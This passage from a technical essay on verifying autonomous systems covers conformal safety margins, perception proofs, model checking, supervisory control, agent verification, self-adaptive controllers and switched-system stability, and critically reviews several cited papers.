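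High coverage needs a lot of data. With only 19 recorded errors, the rule for 99% coverage requires the 20th smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the only valid margin is infinite. A finite margin requires at least 99 recorded errors for 99% coverage, and almost a billion for a miss rate of one in a billion.

The stated probability is also an average over all conditions. If one drive in five is foggy, a margin that always works in clear weather but only half the time in fog still has 90% coverage. The guarantee in the example covers one reading per drive, while a car may take thousands. Engineers can cover a whole drive by recording the largest error on each drive and applying the same rule to those errors.

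### How feedback breaks exchangeability

In a closed loop, the controller's actions affect which perception errors occur next. Suppose a camera system overestimates distances by up to 2 m within 50 m, and by up to 6 m beyond that. Engineers collect errors at 20 m/s, when the car needs 40 m to stop and relies on readings at close range. They calculate a margin of about 2 m, decide that this leaves room to drive faster, and raise the speed to 25 m/s. The car now needs 62.5 m to stop, so it relies on distant readings with errors of up to 6 m, and the margin calculated at the lower speed is too small.

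*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) points out that every change to the controller violates exchangeability in this way. It therefore limits each change. If engineers can show that a new controller increases the errors by at most 0.5 m, they can add 0.5 m to the old margin and collect new data afterwards. Other methods give more weight to past data that resemble what the new controller will encounter, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the weights are hard to calculate for high-dimensional data.

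Adaptive conformal inference corrects the margin after each error instead. At step $t$ it calculates the margin using a working miss rate $\alpha_t$, then updates that rate:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the working rate adjusts. With a target of $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.04, which tends to enlarge the margin, and a success raises it by 0.01. Four successes therefore offset one miss, and the long-run miss rate approaches 20%. The miss rate approaches this target even without exchangeability, because a long series of misses eventually makes the margin infinite. If the working rate starts at 0.2, the actual miss rate is within 1.7 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps, but may be up to 17 points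 away after 100.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to a filter that learns a safety value from camera images. The filter predicts how safe the main controller's next action will be and subtracts a margin based on its past overestimates. If the result is too low, the filter switches to a learned backup controller. In one experiment, a simulated car had to reach a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps. A step counts as unsafe if the learned safety value is negative.

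| Controller | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller alone | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Filter with fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive filter, 40% target miss rate | 44.0 | 1.32 |
| Adaptive filter, 10% target miss rate | 19.9 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter was much safer than the fixed one by this measure, and at the 40% setting it also reached slightly more goals. With either filter, the system lost most of the main controller's performance. In a simpler simulation with random changes to speed and steering, runs of about 600 steps averaged 3.4 unsafe steps with the fixed filter and 2.4 with the adaptive one.

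Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft because it limits only the average rate of misses. With a 20% target, all the misses could occur as the car approaches obstacles. The filter also measures its errors against a later value from the same learned function, not against the true danger. If that function consistently rates a dangerous state as safe, the filter registers no error and the margin does not grow.

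### Specifying what a camera should recognise

A braking rule is easy to specify because its terms are measurable quantities. A requirement that the camera recognise pedestrians is harder to specify because it would need a definition, in terms of pixel values, of every image that contains a pedestrian. Even an 8-by-16-pixel image with 256 shades of grey has about $10^{308}$ possible versions, and nobody has a formula for which of them show a runway, let alone a pedestrian.

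Engineers can specify that small changes to the pixels of a given image must not alter a perception network's output much. Meeting this requirement can rule out some deliberate attacks, such as one in *GUARDIAN* (2026) that alters camera images to steer a simulated taxiing aircraft off the runway. But the requirement covers only images close to the chosen ones, and a network could meet it while missing a pedestrian in both the original image and every slightly altered version.

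In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a neural network that generates images. They trained it on 10,000 simulated images from a 200 m stretch of one runway. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that account for other variation, such as where the aircraft is relative to the painted dashes. Joining this generator to the controller produces a network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, few enough for reachability tools to handle. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large set of starting states and settles near the centre within 16 seconds. The result was inconclusive for an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards.

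The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues checked how representative these were by measuring the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. This can reveal training images that the generator fails to reproduce, but not conditions that the training set never included, such as a wet runway or a low sun.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities. They studied TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing taxiing system, using 11,108 images. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet classified its heading correctly 67.5% of the time and as turned to the left 30.4% of the time. A model checker then took less than a tenth of a second to calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the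 taxiway. They also added a guard that rejects images associated with errors and takes another picture, which raised heading accuracy from 70% to 76% and lowered the calculated risk.

The calculation assumes that the images represent operating conditions and that errors occur independently at the rates in the table. With independent errors, TaxiNet would classify a straight heading as left three times in a row about 2.8% of the time. If glare caused the first error and persisted, the probability could be close to 30%.

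The most recent advance concerns emergency braking. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Using an existing image generator for a greyscale camera, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38% undecided. For a colour camera, they built a generator with extra inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. They settled more than 80% of the cells, and nearly all of the rest had not yet been analysed.

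Each colour image has 3,072 values, about 2,000 times fewer than a full-HD frame. The colour results use a simpler perception network than the original benchmark. The generator learned from simulated images, and no formal guarantee relates its output to a real camera's.

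## Verifying the choices an autonomous system makes

A robot can see a door correctly and steer perfectly, yet still choose the wrong moment to go through it. Choices such as which goal to pursue, when to abort a mission and whom to alert need a different kind of proof from the motion of a braking car. The car's distance and speed vary continuously, but a decision usually has only a few options, and a few facts may be enough to describe the situation. If the options and the possible situations are both finite, a computer can check every combination.

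### Temporal logic

Suppose a delivery robot has to pass through a door that a spring pulls shut. The door can be closed, open or latched open, and the robot can be in the doorway or clear of it, so there are six combinations. The robot can open, latch and unlatch the door, and it can enter the doorway unless the door is closed. The spring may close an unlatched door at any moment.

Temporal logic can express requirements on such a system precisely. It adds operators to ordinary logic, including $\Box$ for "always from now on" and $\Diamond$ for "now or at some later time". The main safety requirement is

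$$\Box\,\neg(\text{doorway} \land \text{closed}),$$

which means that the robot is never in the doorway when the door is closed. A robot that never moved would satisfy this, so it also needs a liveness requirement:

$$\Box(\text{called} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{through}).$$

A temporal logic formula can require that whenever someone calls the robot, it eventually comes through the door. This formula sets no deadline, so a robot that took a year would satisfy it. Timed versions of the logic can add a deadline.

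Similar formulas can differ in important ways. An engineer might write the rule about latching as $\neg\text{enter}\ \mathcal{W}\ \text{latched}$, where $\mathcal{W}$ means "unless". This forbids the robot from entering before the door is first latched, but allows anything afterwards, including entering the next day with the latch off. The formula $\Box(\text{enter} \rightarrow \text{latched})$ requires the door to be latched every time the robot enters.

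### Model checking

A model checker checks whether a finite model satisfies a formula. Starting from the initial state, it follows every possible event from each state it reaches and records the states it has visited. When it finds no new states, it has covered every possible run, including infinite runs, which can only revisit the same states.

If the formula is false, the model checker returns a counterexample. For a door and robot with no rules about latching, a counterexample to the safety requirement is that the robot opens the door, it enters, and then the spring closes the door. To refute an "eventually" formula, the checker searches for a loop in which the required event never happens. The robot could keep opening the door, and the spring could keep closing it before the latch catches. The model allows this even though a real latch would probably catch eventually. An engineer can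 add the assumption that it does and check whether the requirement then holds.

The main weakness of model checking is that the number of states multiplies with each added component. Ten doors with three positions each have 59,049 combinations of positions, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Model checkers use shortcuts to avoid visiting every state separately, but large models can still have too many states to check.

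### Supervisory control

A model checker tests an existing design. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham, who had earlier worked on the internal model principle, showed how to compute a correct design instead. Their theory divides events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can forbid, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. In the example, opening, latching, unlatching and entering are controllable, while the spring closing the door and the robot leaving the doorway are not.

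The computation works backwards from the failure state, in which the robot is in the doorway with the door closed. The robot must also not be in the doorway with the door unlatched, because the spring could then close the door and the supervisor couldn't stop it. The supervisor therefore forbids the two controllable events that lead to that state, which are entering through an unlatched door and unlatching the door while in the doorway.

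| Door | Robot clear of the doorway | Robot in the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Permitted | Failure |
| Open, unlatched | Permitted, but the robot may not enter | Excluded, because the spring may close the door |
| Latched open | Permitted | Permitted, but the robot may not unlatch the door |

The four permitted states are the discrete equivalent of the braking car's safe set, and uncontrollable events correspond to disturbances. This supervisor is also the least restrictive safe one, because allowing either forbidden event would make a failure possible. Keeping the robot in its charging station would be equally safe but would forbid far more than necessary.

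A least restrictive supervisor exists if some safe supervisor exists and the supervisor can observe every event. If uncontrollable events cannot take the system out of either of two sets of safe states, they cannot take it out of the union of those sets, so there is a largest such set. If some events are hidden, there may be no least restrictive supervisor, only several safe ones that each allow something the others forbid.

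Ramadge and Wonham also require that the system always remain able to complete its task. If the door had no latch, the only safe rule would be never to enter, so the computation would show that no supervisor meets both requirements. The engineer would then know that the door needs a latch and that better software could not replace it.

A supervisor only forbids events, so another component has to choose among the permitted actions and decide, for example, when the robot should open the door and whether the delivery is still worth making.

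### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

A programmer can write that component as a belief-desire-intention agent. Its beliefs are its stored information about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. These are all entries in a program's memory, and using these words does not imply that the agent is conscious. The programmer writes plans that specify what the agent should do for a given goal and set of beliefs.

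In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues assign high-level decisions to an agent and leave motion to ordinary feedback controllers. A layer between them turns measurements into facts the agent can use. For a satellite, it might turn a series of fuel-pressure readings into the belief that a thruster is broken.

To verify the agent, engineers list every input it could receive. The model checker tries all combinations of them each time the agent acts, including combinations that make no physical sense. In a cruise-control example, one such combination had the driver braking and accelerating at once, which a faulty sensor might report. Dennis and colleagues use a checker called AJPF, which runs the agent's actual program instead of a simplified model of it. AJPF can return to an earlier point in a run and try another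 branch, but this backtracking makes it slow.

The cruise-control agent has the goal of driving at the speed limit. If it believes that accelerating is safe and the driver is using neither pedal, it accelerates. If it stops believing that it is a safe distance from the car in front, it brakes. Dennis and colleagues proved that

$$\Box(A\,\text{accelerate} \rightarrow B\,\text{safe}),$$

where $A$ marks an action and $B$ a belief. Whenever the agent accelerates, it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front.

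The cruise-control agent must have a positive reason to consider accelerating safe before it does so. This requirement is stronger than the general aim Dennis and colleagues describe, which is to prove that the agent never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe. An agent with no beliefs about safety would meet that weaker requirement even if it drove recklessly.

### Choices and outcomes

The cruise-control proof does not show that the car avoids collisions. Loos and colleagues had already proved that cars never collide if they accelerate only when the gap meets a minimum given by a formula. Together, the two proofs guarantee that the car avoids collisions, provided that the measurements are right and the agent believes the gap is safe only when it meets that minimum.

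Suppose the component that calculates whether a gap is safe leaves out reaction time. When the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 45 m from a stationary vehicle, the component reports that the gap is safe. If the agent then accelerates at 2 m/s² for the half second before the next check, the car hits the vehicle at almost 10 m/s even with full braking at 5 m/s². The agent has still obeyed its rule, because it believed that accelerating was safe. A false belief caused by a bad sensor would have the same effect.

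Dennis and colleagues deliberately limit their claim to the system's choices. A guarantee about outcomes needs a model of the real world, and they argue that the assumptions in such a model are often buried too deeply for users to find. They instead add assumptions openly, one at a time. In one example, a robot searches a three-by-three grid for a person trapped under rubble. Model checking shows that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. If its sensors and motors also work correctly and the person stays still, then the robot finds the person. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person could keep moving to squares the robot has already searched.

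Regulators may ask whether an agent decides as a human operator would with the same information, and proofs about the agent's choices can show whether it does. These proofs can also distinguish the two speeding cars described earlier, because a formula can refer to what each car believes about the speed limit.

### Satellites and vehicle platoons

Dennis and colleagues also applied the method to software for satellites that fly in formation. Its developers had not written it with verification in mind, and had already tested it in simulation and on a physical test rig. Model checking still found situations that the software did not handle. In one, the agent detected another broken thruster after it had already aborted a manoeuvre. In another, a thruster failed again after the agent had repaired it. The developers added plans for these cases.

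The table shows how the checks grew as more things could go wrong. All of them ran on a laptop.

| Situation | What the proof establishes | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thruster can fail | If planning and manoeuvres succeed, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| One thruster can fail | The same, if the thruster can always be repaired | 2,890 | 7 min |
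| Any of three thrusters can fail | If planning and manoeuvres succeed, the satellite eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 79 min |
| A leader directs four satellites | If all of them respond, the leader eventually believes that they have changed from a square to a line | 3,333 | 65 min |

These numbers are small for model checking, and Dennis and colleagues call the slowness of the technology their most urgent problem. They could not extend the second proof to failures of the other two thrusters because the extra assumptions made the formula too large.

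In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016), Kamali, Dennis and colleagues divided the verification between two model checkers. In a platoon, a professional driver leads and other vehicles follow automatically at gaps of about 5 m. A vehicle that wants to join in the middle asks the leader. Before agreeing, the leader tells another vehicle to open a gap of about 17 m. One of the model checkers, AJPF, checked the agent program of one vehicle against all possible messages and perceptions. It proved, for example, that a vehicle never starts changing lanes to join unless it believes the leader has agreed, and never turns on automatic steering unless it believes it is close enough to the vehicle in front. The AJPF check took about 12 hours.

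A second checker, Uppaal, checked the timing of a platoon with a leader and three other vehicles. Its model left out the agents' reasoning and kept only what they sent and received, and each property took less than three seconds to check. Kamali and colleagues prove that the two sets of results can be combined. Their proof assumes that the agents compute instantly, and it relies on the fact that no requirement mixes beliefs with deadlines. They report no faults in the software.

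The numbers in the timed model still have to be right. Uppaal proved that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds and leaving between 30 and 50. These limits fit a model in which changing the gap takes 15 to 25 seconds, but the paper lists 5 to 15 seconds for that step. With the shorter times, the proven lower limit for joining would be wrong, because a vehicle could join in as little as 30 seconds. One of the printed figures is probably a mistake, and anyone relying on the proof would have to find out which.

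A more serious gap is that the verified program does not handle communication delays. The developers had planned one procedure to keep the platoon safe during a short delay and another to dissolve it after a long one, but AJPF could not verify any property when these procedures were included. The proofs therefore leave out the decision to abandon the platoon, one of the most important the software would have to make. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later divided the problem further by also verifying spatial properties separately.

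Researchers have used model checking on many other machines. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) lists work on certifying pilotless aircraft, on robot swarms, and on robots that assist astronauts.

### The Care-O-bot home assistant

The Care-O-bot is a domestic assistant robot in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. Sensors monitor the house and its occupants. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes how groups of high-level rules control the robot's movement, speech and lights, and how researchers used model checking to verify the decisions these rules produce.

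Automatic checking is also useful because occupants can create their own behaviours. Suppose the robot has a rule to announce that the fridge door is open, and an occupant adds a higher-priority rule to go to the front door whenever something moves outside. Each rule works by itself, but on a windy day a moving branch could keep triggering the new rule, and the robot would never announce that the fridge door was open. A model checker could find this loop before the occupant started using the rule. The researchers provided verification support for such user-defined behaviours, but the variety of homes and occupants remains an open problem.

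### The handover study

Model checking can give a badly wrong answer when the model omits a common failure. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) compares proof, simulation and experiment on a single task, in which a robot called BERT 2 hands a table leg to a person. The robot should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. The target success rate for handovers was 95% in a factory and 60% in a research laboratory.

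For the proof, they used a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely a formula is to be true. They assumed that the person always behaved correctly and that each sensor was right 95% of the time. The calculated success rate was 99.9995%, well above both targets. However, only 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded. The simulated robot sometimes dropped the leg, which the formal model had not included as a possibility.

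The simulation overestimated how often the robot would drop the leg. The real robot picked up and carried the leg 100 times and dropped it three times. Ten volunteers then attempted ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this is consistent with a true success rate of roughly 80% to 93%, so the robot probably misses the factory target, contrary to the proof.

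Only two of the 12 failures were drops. In seven, the robot did not detect that the person was pulling, and in three it did not detect the person's hand. The formal model included sensor errors but let the robot keep checking for up to 100 seconds. If errors are independent, three sensors that are each right 95% of the time are all right on 86% of checks, and repeated checks soon bring the chance of success close to 100%. But Webster and colleagues attribute the missed pulls to people pulling too gently, and checking again helps little if the person keeps pulling just as gently.

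The researchers then adjusted the simulation to match the failures they had seen, and 87.8% of 500 new runs succeeded. A revised formal model also agreed closely with the experiment. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers fitted both models to the same experiment they were compared with. Predicting the results of a new experiment would be a better test. The 88% may also be too high for the general public, since eight of the ten volunteers had experience of robotics and all ten practised until they succeeded three times in a row.

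The comparison was still valuable because each method exposed something another had missed. The simulation revealed the dropped legs, and the experiment showed how often they really occurred and which sensors failed. The proof covered every run of its model, but none of those runs included a dropped leg.

### Learned policies without a symbolic layer

Many current systems make decisions with a neural network trained on examples or by trial and error. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no stored belief called "safe" and no written plan, so a formula about beliefs has nothing to refer to and the method of Dennis and colleagues does not apply.

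Engineers can respond by dividing the system differently, using learned components for perception and movement and a symbolic agent for the main decisions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes the choice as a compromise, since symbolic methods are often easier to understand and verify but learned ones usually cope better with large problems. The division works well for a platoon, where the agent makes only a few decisions and each depends on a few facts. It is less convincing for judging whether a cyclist is about to swerve. A learned component would have to make that judgement and pass it to the agent as a belief, so the proof would not cover most of the difficulty.

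Another option is to let the network choose and have a supervisor forbid unsafe choices, much as a safety filter does for continuous motion. This requires the network's outputs to correspond to events the supervisor can recognise. The supervisor can easily forbid a command such as "enter the doorway", but if the network outputs wheel speeds, another component must work out when the robot is about to enter.

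In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) favour combining learned and explicitly programmed decision-making, but argue that the choice between them is not the central problem, because many difficulties would remain even if every system were programmed by traditional methods, or if researchers could fully explain neural networks and prove them correct. In their example, a customer might reasonably ask whether a robot that parks cars would notice a child left in the back seat or a pet asleep under the car, and what it would do next. Developers cannot list all such situations in advance, and it is unclear what the robot should do in some of those they can list.

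This problem affects symbolic agents too, because a programmer chooses which facts the agents can hold beliefs about. If the parking robot's program has no belief for "animal under the car", the robot could start moving while a cat is sleeping beneath it, without violating any formula about its beliefs.

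## Systems that change their own controllers and goals

A programmer could give the parking robot a belief about animals under the car, and a more capable robot might make such changes to itself. In both cases, proofs about the old program would not cover the new one. Engineers can prove the required properties again after every change, or they can include the changes in the model and prove properties of the whole process. In the 1940s, cyberneticists built a machine that changed its own controller.

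### The homeostat

W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat to test ideas about how brains adapt, and described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952). It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose angle determines the current the unit sends to the other three. These currents turn the other magnets, which changes the currents again. The magnets either settle at their central positions or swing away from them faster and faster, depending on the direction and strength of the connections.

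A second feedback loop acts on the first. When a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a relay closes and a switch replaces some of that unit's connection settings with values Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The switch keeps stepping until the magnet returns. Four switches with 25 positions each give $25^4 = 390{,}625$ combinations. Ashby called such a system ultrastable. It has essential variables, which it must keep within limits. It discards any settings that drive these variables towards their limits and keeps the first settings that do not.

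In one test, Ashby reversed a connection by hand, and the machine found a stable setting on its first try. When he reversed the connection again, it rejected three settings and kept the fourth. He also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he had not considered when designing the machine. It again found a stable setting, but that setting suited only the plant with the fibre in place, and the machine became unstable when he lifted the fibre away.

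Ashby compared the homeostat with an autopilot connected backwards to an aircraft's ailerons. Connected this way, an ordinary autopilot would increase every roll "to the very end", whereas an ultrastable one would try other settings until one levelled the aircraft. He concluded that an ultrastable autopilot "could safely be joined to the ailerons at random". But if one setting in ten works and the autopilot tries a new one every two seconds, the search takes 20 seconds on average, and about 12% of searches last longer than 40 seconds. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) more cautiously says that ultrastability gives a system a chance of finding parameters that bring its variables back within limits. To prove safety, an engineer would have to trigger the search early enough for the aircraft to survive until it ended.

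Ashby also saw that the machine as a whole never changes its rules. Its state consists of four magnet angles and four switch positions, which together determine what it does next. A verifier can therefore treat a self-changing system as a fixed system with a larger state, if the model includes every setting the system could adopt. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which proposes a cybernetics of AI agents, describes a similar arrangement, in which a second regulator uses the first one's performance history to choose among the available control laws.

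### Monitor, analyse, plan, execute

Self-adaptive software often has a second loop, called MAPE-K, that monitors the running system, analyses whether it needs to change, plans a change and executes it. The K stands for the knowledge that the four steps share. In these terms, the homeostat's relay does the monitoring and analysis, and the planning step takes the next random number.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* compares MAPE-K with the belief-desire-intention agents of the previous section. A MAPE-K loop typically supervises another system and keeps it within acceptable limits, while an agent pursues goals and chooses among plans. The loop's logs help to trace what changed, and the agent's beliefs and goals help to explain why it made a choice. The workshop report suggests four ways to combine them:

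- An agent does the analysis and planning inside the loop, as in a pipeline-inspection system that reconfigures itself when its skills perform badly.
- The loop changes the agent's plans or goals, for example when an underwater vehicle's battery runs low.
- An agent switches between several loops, one for each phase of a mission.
- An agent acts as an independent safety system and intercepts another controller's unsafe actions, an arrangement suited to nuclear inspection.

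Changing the agent's plans creates the most work for a verifier, since any earlier model-checking proof covered only the old plans. If the agent just switches between a few prepared controllers, engineers can verify each one in advance, though they must also account for the switching.

The workshop report recommends updating the evidence for a system's safety as the system changes, using monitors, tests during operation and records of each reconfiguration. Whether a system can also repeat its proofs during operation depends on how long they take. CORA needed 33 seconds for the quadrotor, so a drone with a suitable computer might check a new controller while still flying with the old one. The 12-hour check of the platooning agent would have to run while the vehicle was off the road. The report also proposes machine-checkable contracts that list each component's assumptions and guarantees.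 If a modified component still meets its contract, engineers do not need to repeat a proof that relied only on the contract.

A new proof may not apply immediately. Suppose somebody raises the thermostat's range from 64–66°F to 66–68°F while the house is at 65°F. The earlier argument shows that the new range is an invariant set, but the house is outside it, so the guarantee begins only when the house reaches 66°F. Before changing controllers, a system needs to check that the new controller has an invariant set and that the plant is already in it. Until then, it can keep the old controller running, unless a fault has made that controller unsafe.

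### Autonomy and agency

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, take the other approach and include the changes in the model. They define autonomy as the ability to produce control actions without outside intervention under a fixed control architecture, and agency as the ability to change that architecture during operation, so a system can be fully autonomous without having any agency. They distinguish five levels, each of which includes the abilities of those below it. The table illustrates the levels with cruise-control examples.

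| Level | What the system can change | Cruise-control example | Type of dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Follows one throttle rule | Fixed |
| 2 | Its memory and parameters | Adjusts the rule as the engine wears | Time-varying |
| 3 | Which prepared controller or tool it uses | Switches to a separate rule for hills | Switched |
| 4 | How its components connect | Adds a route planner between the sensors and the throttle | Hybrid, with a changing structure |
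| 5 | Its goals and overall design | Decides to save fuel instead of time | Hybrid, with an evolving design |

Eslami and Yu place an AI agent's reasoning, memory and document retrieval at level 2 and its calls to outside tools at level 3. The homeostat would also be at level 3, since its switches choose among prepared settings.

### Stable controllers, unstable switching

A system can become unstable by switching between controllers that are each stable. TU Delft's *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems*, a set of lecture slides, gives a standard example with two modes, where a mode is the closed loop under one particular controller:

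$$\text{Mode 1:}\quad \dot x_1 = -x_1 + 10x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -100x_1 - x_2$$

$$\text{Mode 2:}\quad \dot x_1 = -x_1 + 100x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -10x_1 - x_2$$

In either mode alone, the state spirals in towards zero. Mode 1's spiral is about 3.2 times as high as it is wide, and mode 2's is stretched sideways by the same ratio. Suppose the system uses mode 1 whenever $x_1$ and $x_2$ have opposite signs and mode 2 whenever they have the same sign. From a point on the horizontal axis, mode 1 carries the state a quarter-turn to the vertical axis, where it is farther from zero. Mode 2 then carries it another quarter-turn, back to the horizontal axis and farther out still.

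Each quarter-turn takes a twentieth of a second and leaves the state about three times as far from zero, so after a full turn it is 82 times as far away. If the two modes were exchanged, the same rule would cut the state's distance from zero to less than a third at each quarter-turn.

Lyapunov functions, the energy-like functions used earlier to prove stability, explain the growth. Mode 1 has $V_1 = 10x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and mode 2 has $V_2 = x_1^2 + 10x_2^2$. Each falls at a rate of 2 per second while its mode is active. But at the point $(1, 0)$, switching from mode 2 to mode 1 raises the active mode's function from $V_2 = 1$ to $V_1 = 10$, even though the state has not moved.

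If a single function falls in every mode, the system is stable however it switches. Otherwise, it needs enough time between switches for the added energy to die away. Let $\mu$ be the largest factor by which a switch can raise the energy and $\lambda$ the slowest rate at which any mode reduces it. After $N$ switches in $T$ seconds,

$$V(T) \le \mu^N e^{-\lambda T}\, V(0).$$

This limit shrinks over time if the average time between switches, called the average dwell time, satisfies

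$$\tau > \frac{\ln \mu}{\lambda}.$$

With $\mu = 4$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ per second, the system needs about 2.8 seconds between switches, because the energy takes that long to fall by a factor of four. For the two modes above, $\mu = 10$ and $\lambda = 2$, so the system needs 1.15 seconds. The condition generally requires a longer wait than necessary, but here it is almost exact. If the system switches every 1.142 seconds, always when the state is on an axis, the state grows by nearly 1% per switch.

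Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that a system switching among stable linear systems remains stable if it switches slowly enough on average. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) explains that this condition allows a few extra switches in short bursts, but once the system has used them, it may switch only once per dwell time.

A burst of switches can still break a safety limit. In the two-mode example, three badly timed switches can take the state 27 times as far from zero before it starts to settle. Also, a system that is stable when every gap between switches has at least a certain length may not be stable when only the average gap does. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives an example.

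### A shared stability budget

Agents may retune a controller, wait for a tool and switch strategies all at once. Eslami and Yu combine these effects in one condition, which in the notation above is

$$\lambda > L_\theta\rho + L_d\eta + \beta\bar\tau + \frac{\ln\mu_\sigma}{\tau_\sigma} + \frac{\ln\mu_c}{\tau_c}.$$

The left side is the rate at which the energy falls when nothing else changes. On the right, $\rho$ limits how fast the controller's parameters adapt, $\eta$ limits how fast the goals and design change, and $\bar\tau$ is the longest total delay from sensing, reasoning and tools. The constants $L_\theta$, $L_d$ and $\beta$ measure how much harm each of these does. The last two terms account for the harm from switching controllers and reconnecting components.

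Eslami and Yu call this a stability budget because every kind of change uses up part of the same margin. For example, if adaptation and delay each reduce the margin by 0.1 in the system with $\mu = 4$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, 0.3 remains, and the required time between switches rises from 2.8 to 4.6 seconds. An agent that takes longer to compute must therefore switch less often. Parts of this result appeared earlier in Vu and Morgansen's *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays* (2009), which combined limits on delay with an average dwell time.

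The assumptions of the theorem behind the full condition contradict each other unless the adjustable parameters are zero. The theorem requires a Lyapunov function that is positive whenever those parameters are non-zero, but also requires the function to fall towards zero while they stay fixed. Eslami and Yu's simpler theorem, on adaptation and switching, avoids the contradiction because its Lyapunov function depends only on the plant's state. The full theorem can be repaired in the same way, using a function that depends only on the plant's state and the agent's memory.

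This repair still does not handle changes of goal. The theorem requires that a change raise the energy only in proportion to its current value. If a car is holding exactly 65 mph, its energy is zero. Changing the target to 55 mph makes the energy positive, which violates the condition because any multiple of zero is zero. The condition can cover a change in how strongly the car corrects its speed, as long as the target stays the same.

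### The simulations

Eslami and Yu tested the condition on a simulated system with two modes. For $\mu = 2.2$ and $\lambda = 0.609$, without delay or adaptation, the condition guarantees stability if switches are more than 1.30 seconds apart. They report an observed boundary of about 1.2 seconds in the text but about 1.35 in the caption of their stability map. The first value is consistent with the theorem, but a boundary of 1.35 would contradict it, because the system would be unstable at some dwell times for which the theorem guarantees stability.

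Two simulations then combined all three effects. With slow adaptation, 4 seconds between switches and a delay of 0.03 seconds, the combined effects were 0.217 under the budget and the system settled. With fast adaptation, 0.4 seconds between switches and a delay of 0.2 seconds, they exceeded the budget by 4.662 and the system diverged.

These results are weak evidence for the condition. The two runs lie far from the boundary, one on each side, so they would look much the same if the formula were wrong by a factor of two. The adapting parameter does not appear in the printed equation for the plant, so adaptation could not have caused the divergence, although it accounts for more than half of the excess over the budget. Eslami and Yu call the sign of the margin a reliable early indicator of instability, but their condition is sufficient for stability, not necessary, so a system that exceeds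 its budget may still be stable.

The constants $\mu$ and $\lambda$ are also doubtful. Eslami and Yu estimate them from the modes' eigenvalues, which cannot determine $\mu$. The two modes in the TU Delft example have the same eigenvalues and a $\mu$ of 10, but two identical modes would also share eigenvalues and have a $\mu$ of 1. The simulated plant also has a delayed term that the estimate of $\lambda$ leaves out. At zero delay, this term reduces the second mode's slowest decay rate from 0.609 to about 0.10 per second. With that rate and the same $\mu$, the formula would require 7.7 seconds between switches instead of 1.30.

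### Applying the conditions to real agents

An engineer can enforce some parts of the budget without understanding how the agent makes decisions. A timer can block a second switch until enough time has passed. A time limit on tool calls can cap the delay, provided the system has a safe fallback when a call fails.

Hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for switching in each direction, can also guarantee a minimum time between switches. The thermostat's thresholds are 64°F and 66°F, so if the temperature changes by at most 0.1°F per minute, the furnace cannot switch more than once every 20 minutes. Eslami and Yu prove the general version of this rule. But either method could block an urgent switch. A car that has just changed controllers may need to brake one second later, so its emergency braking should bypass the timer, and the proof has to account for this exception.

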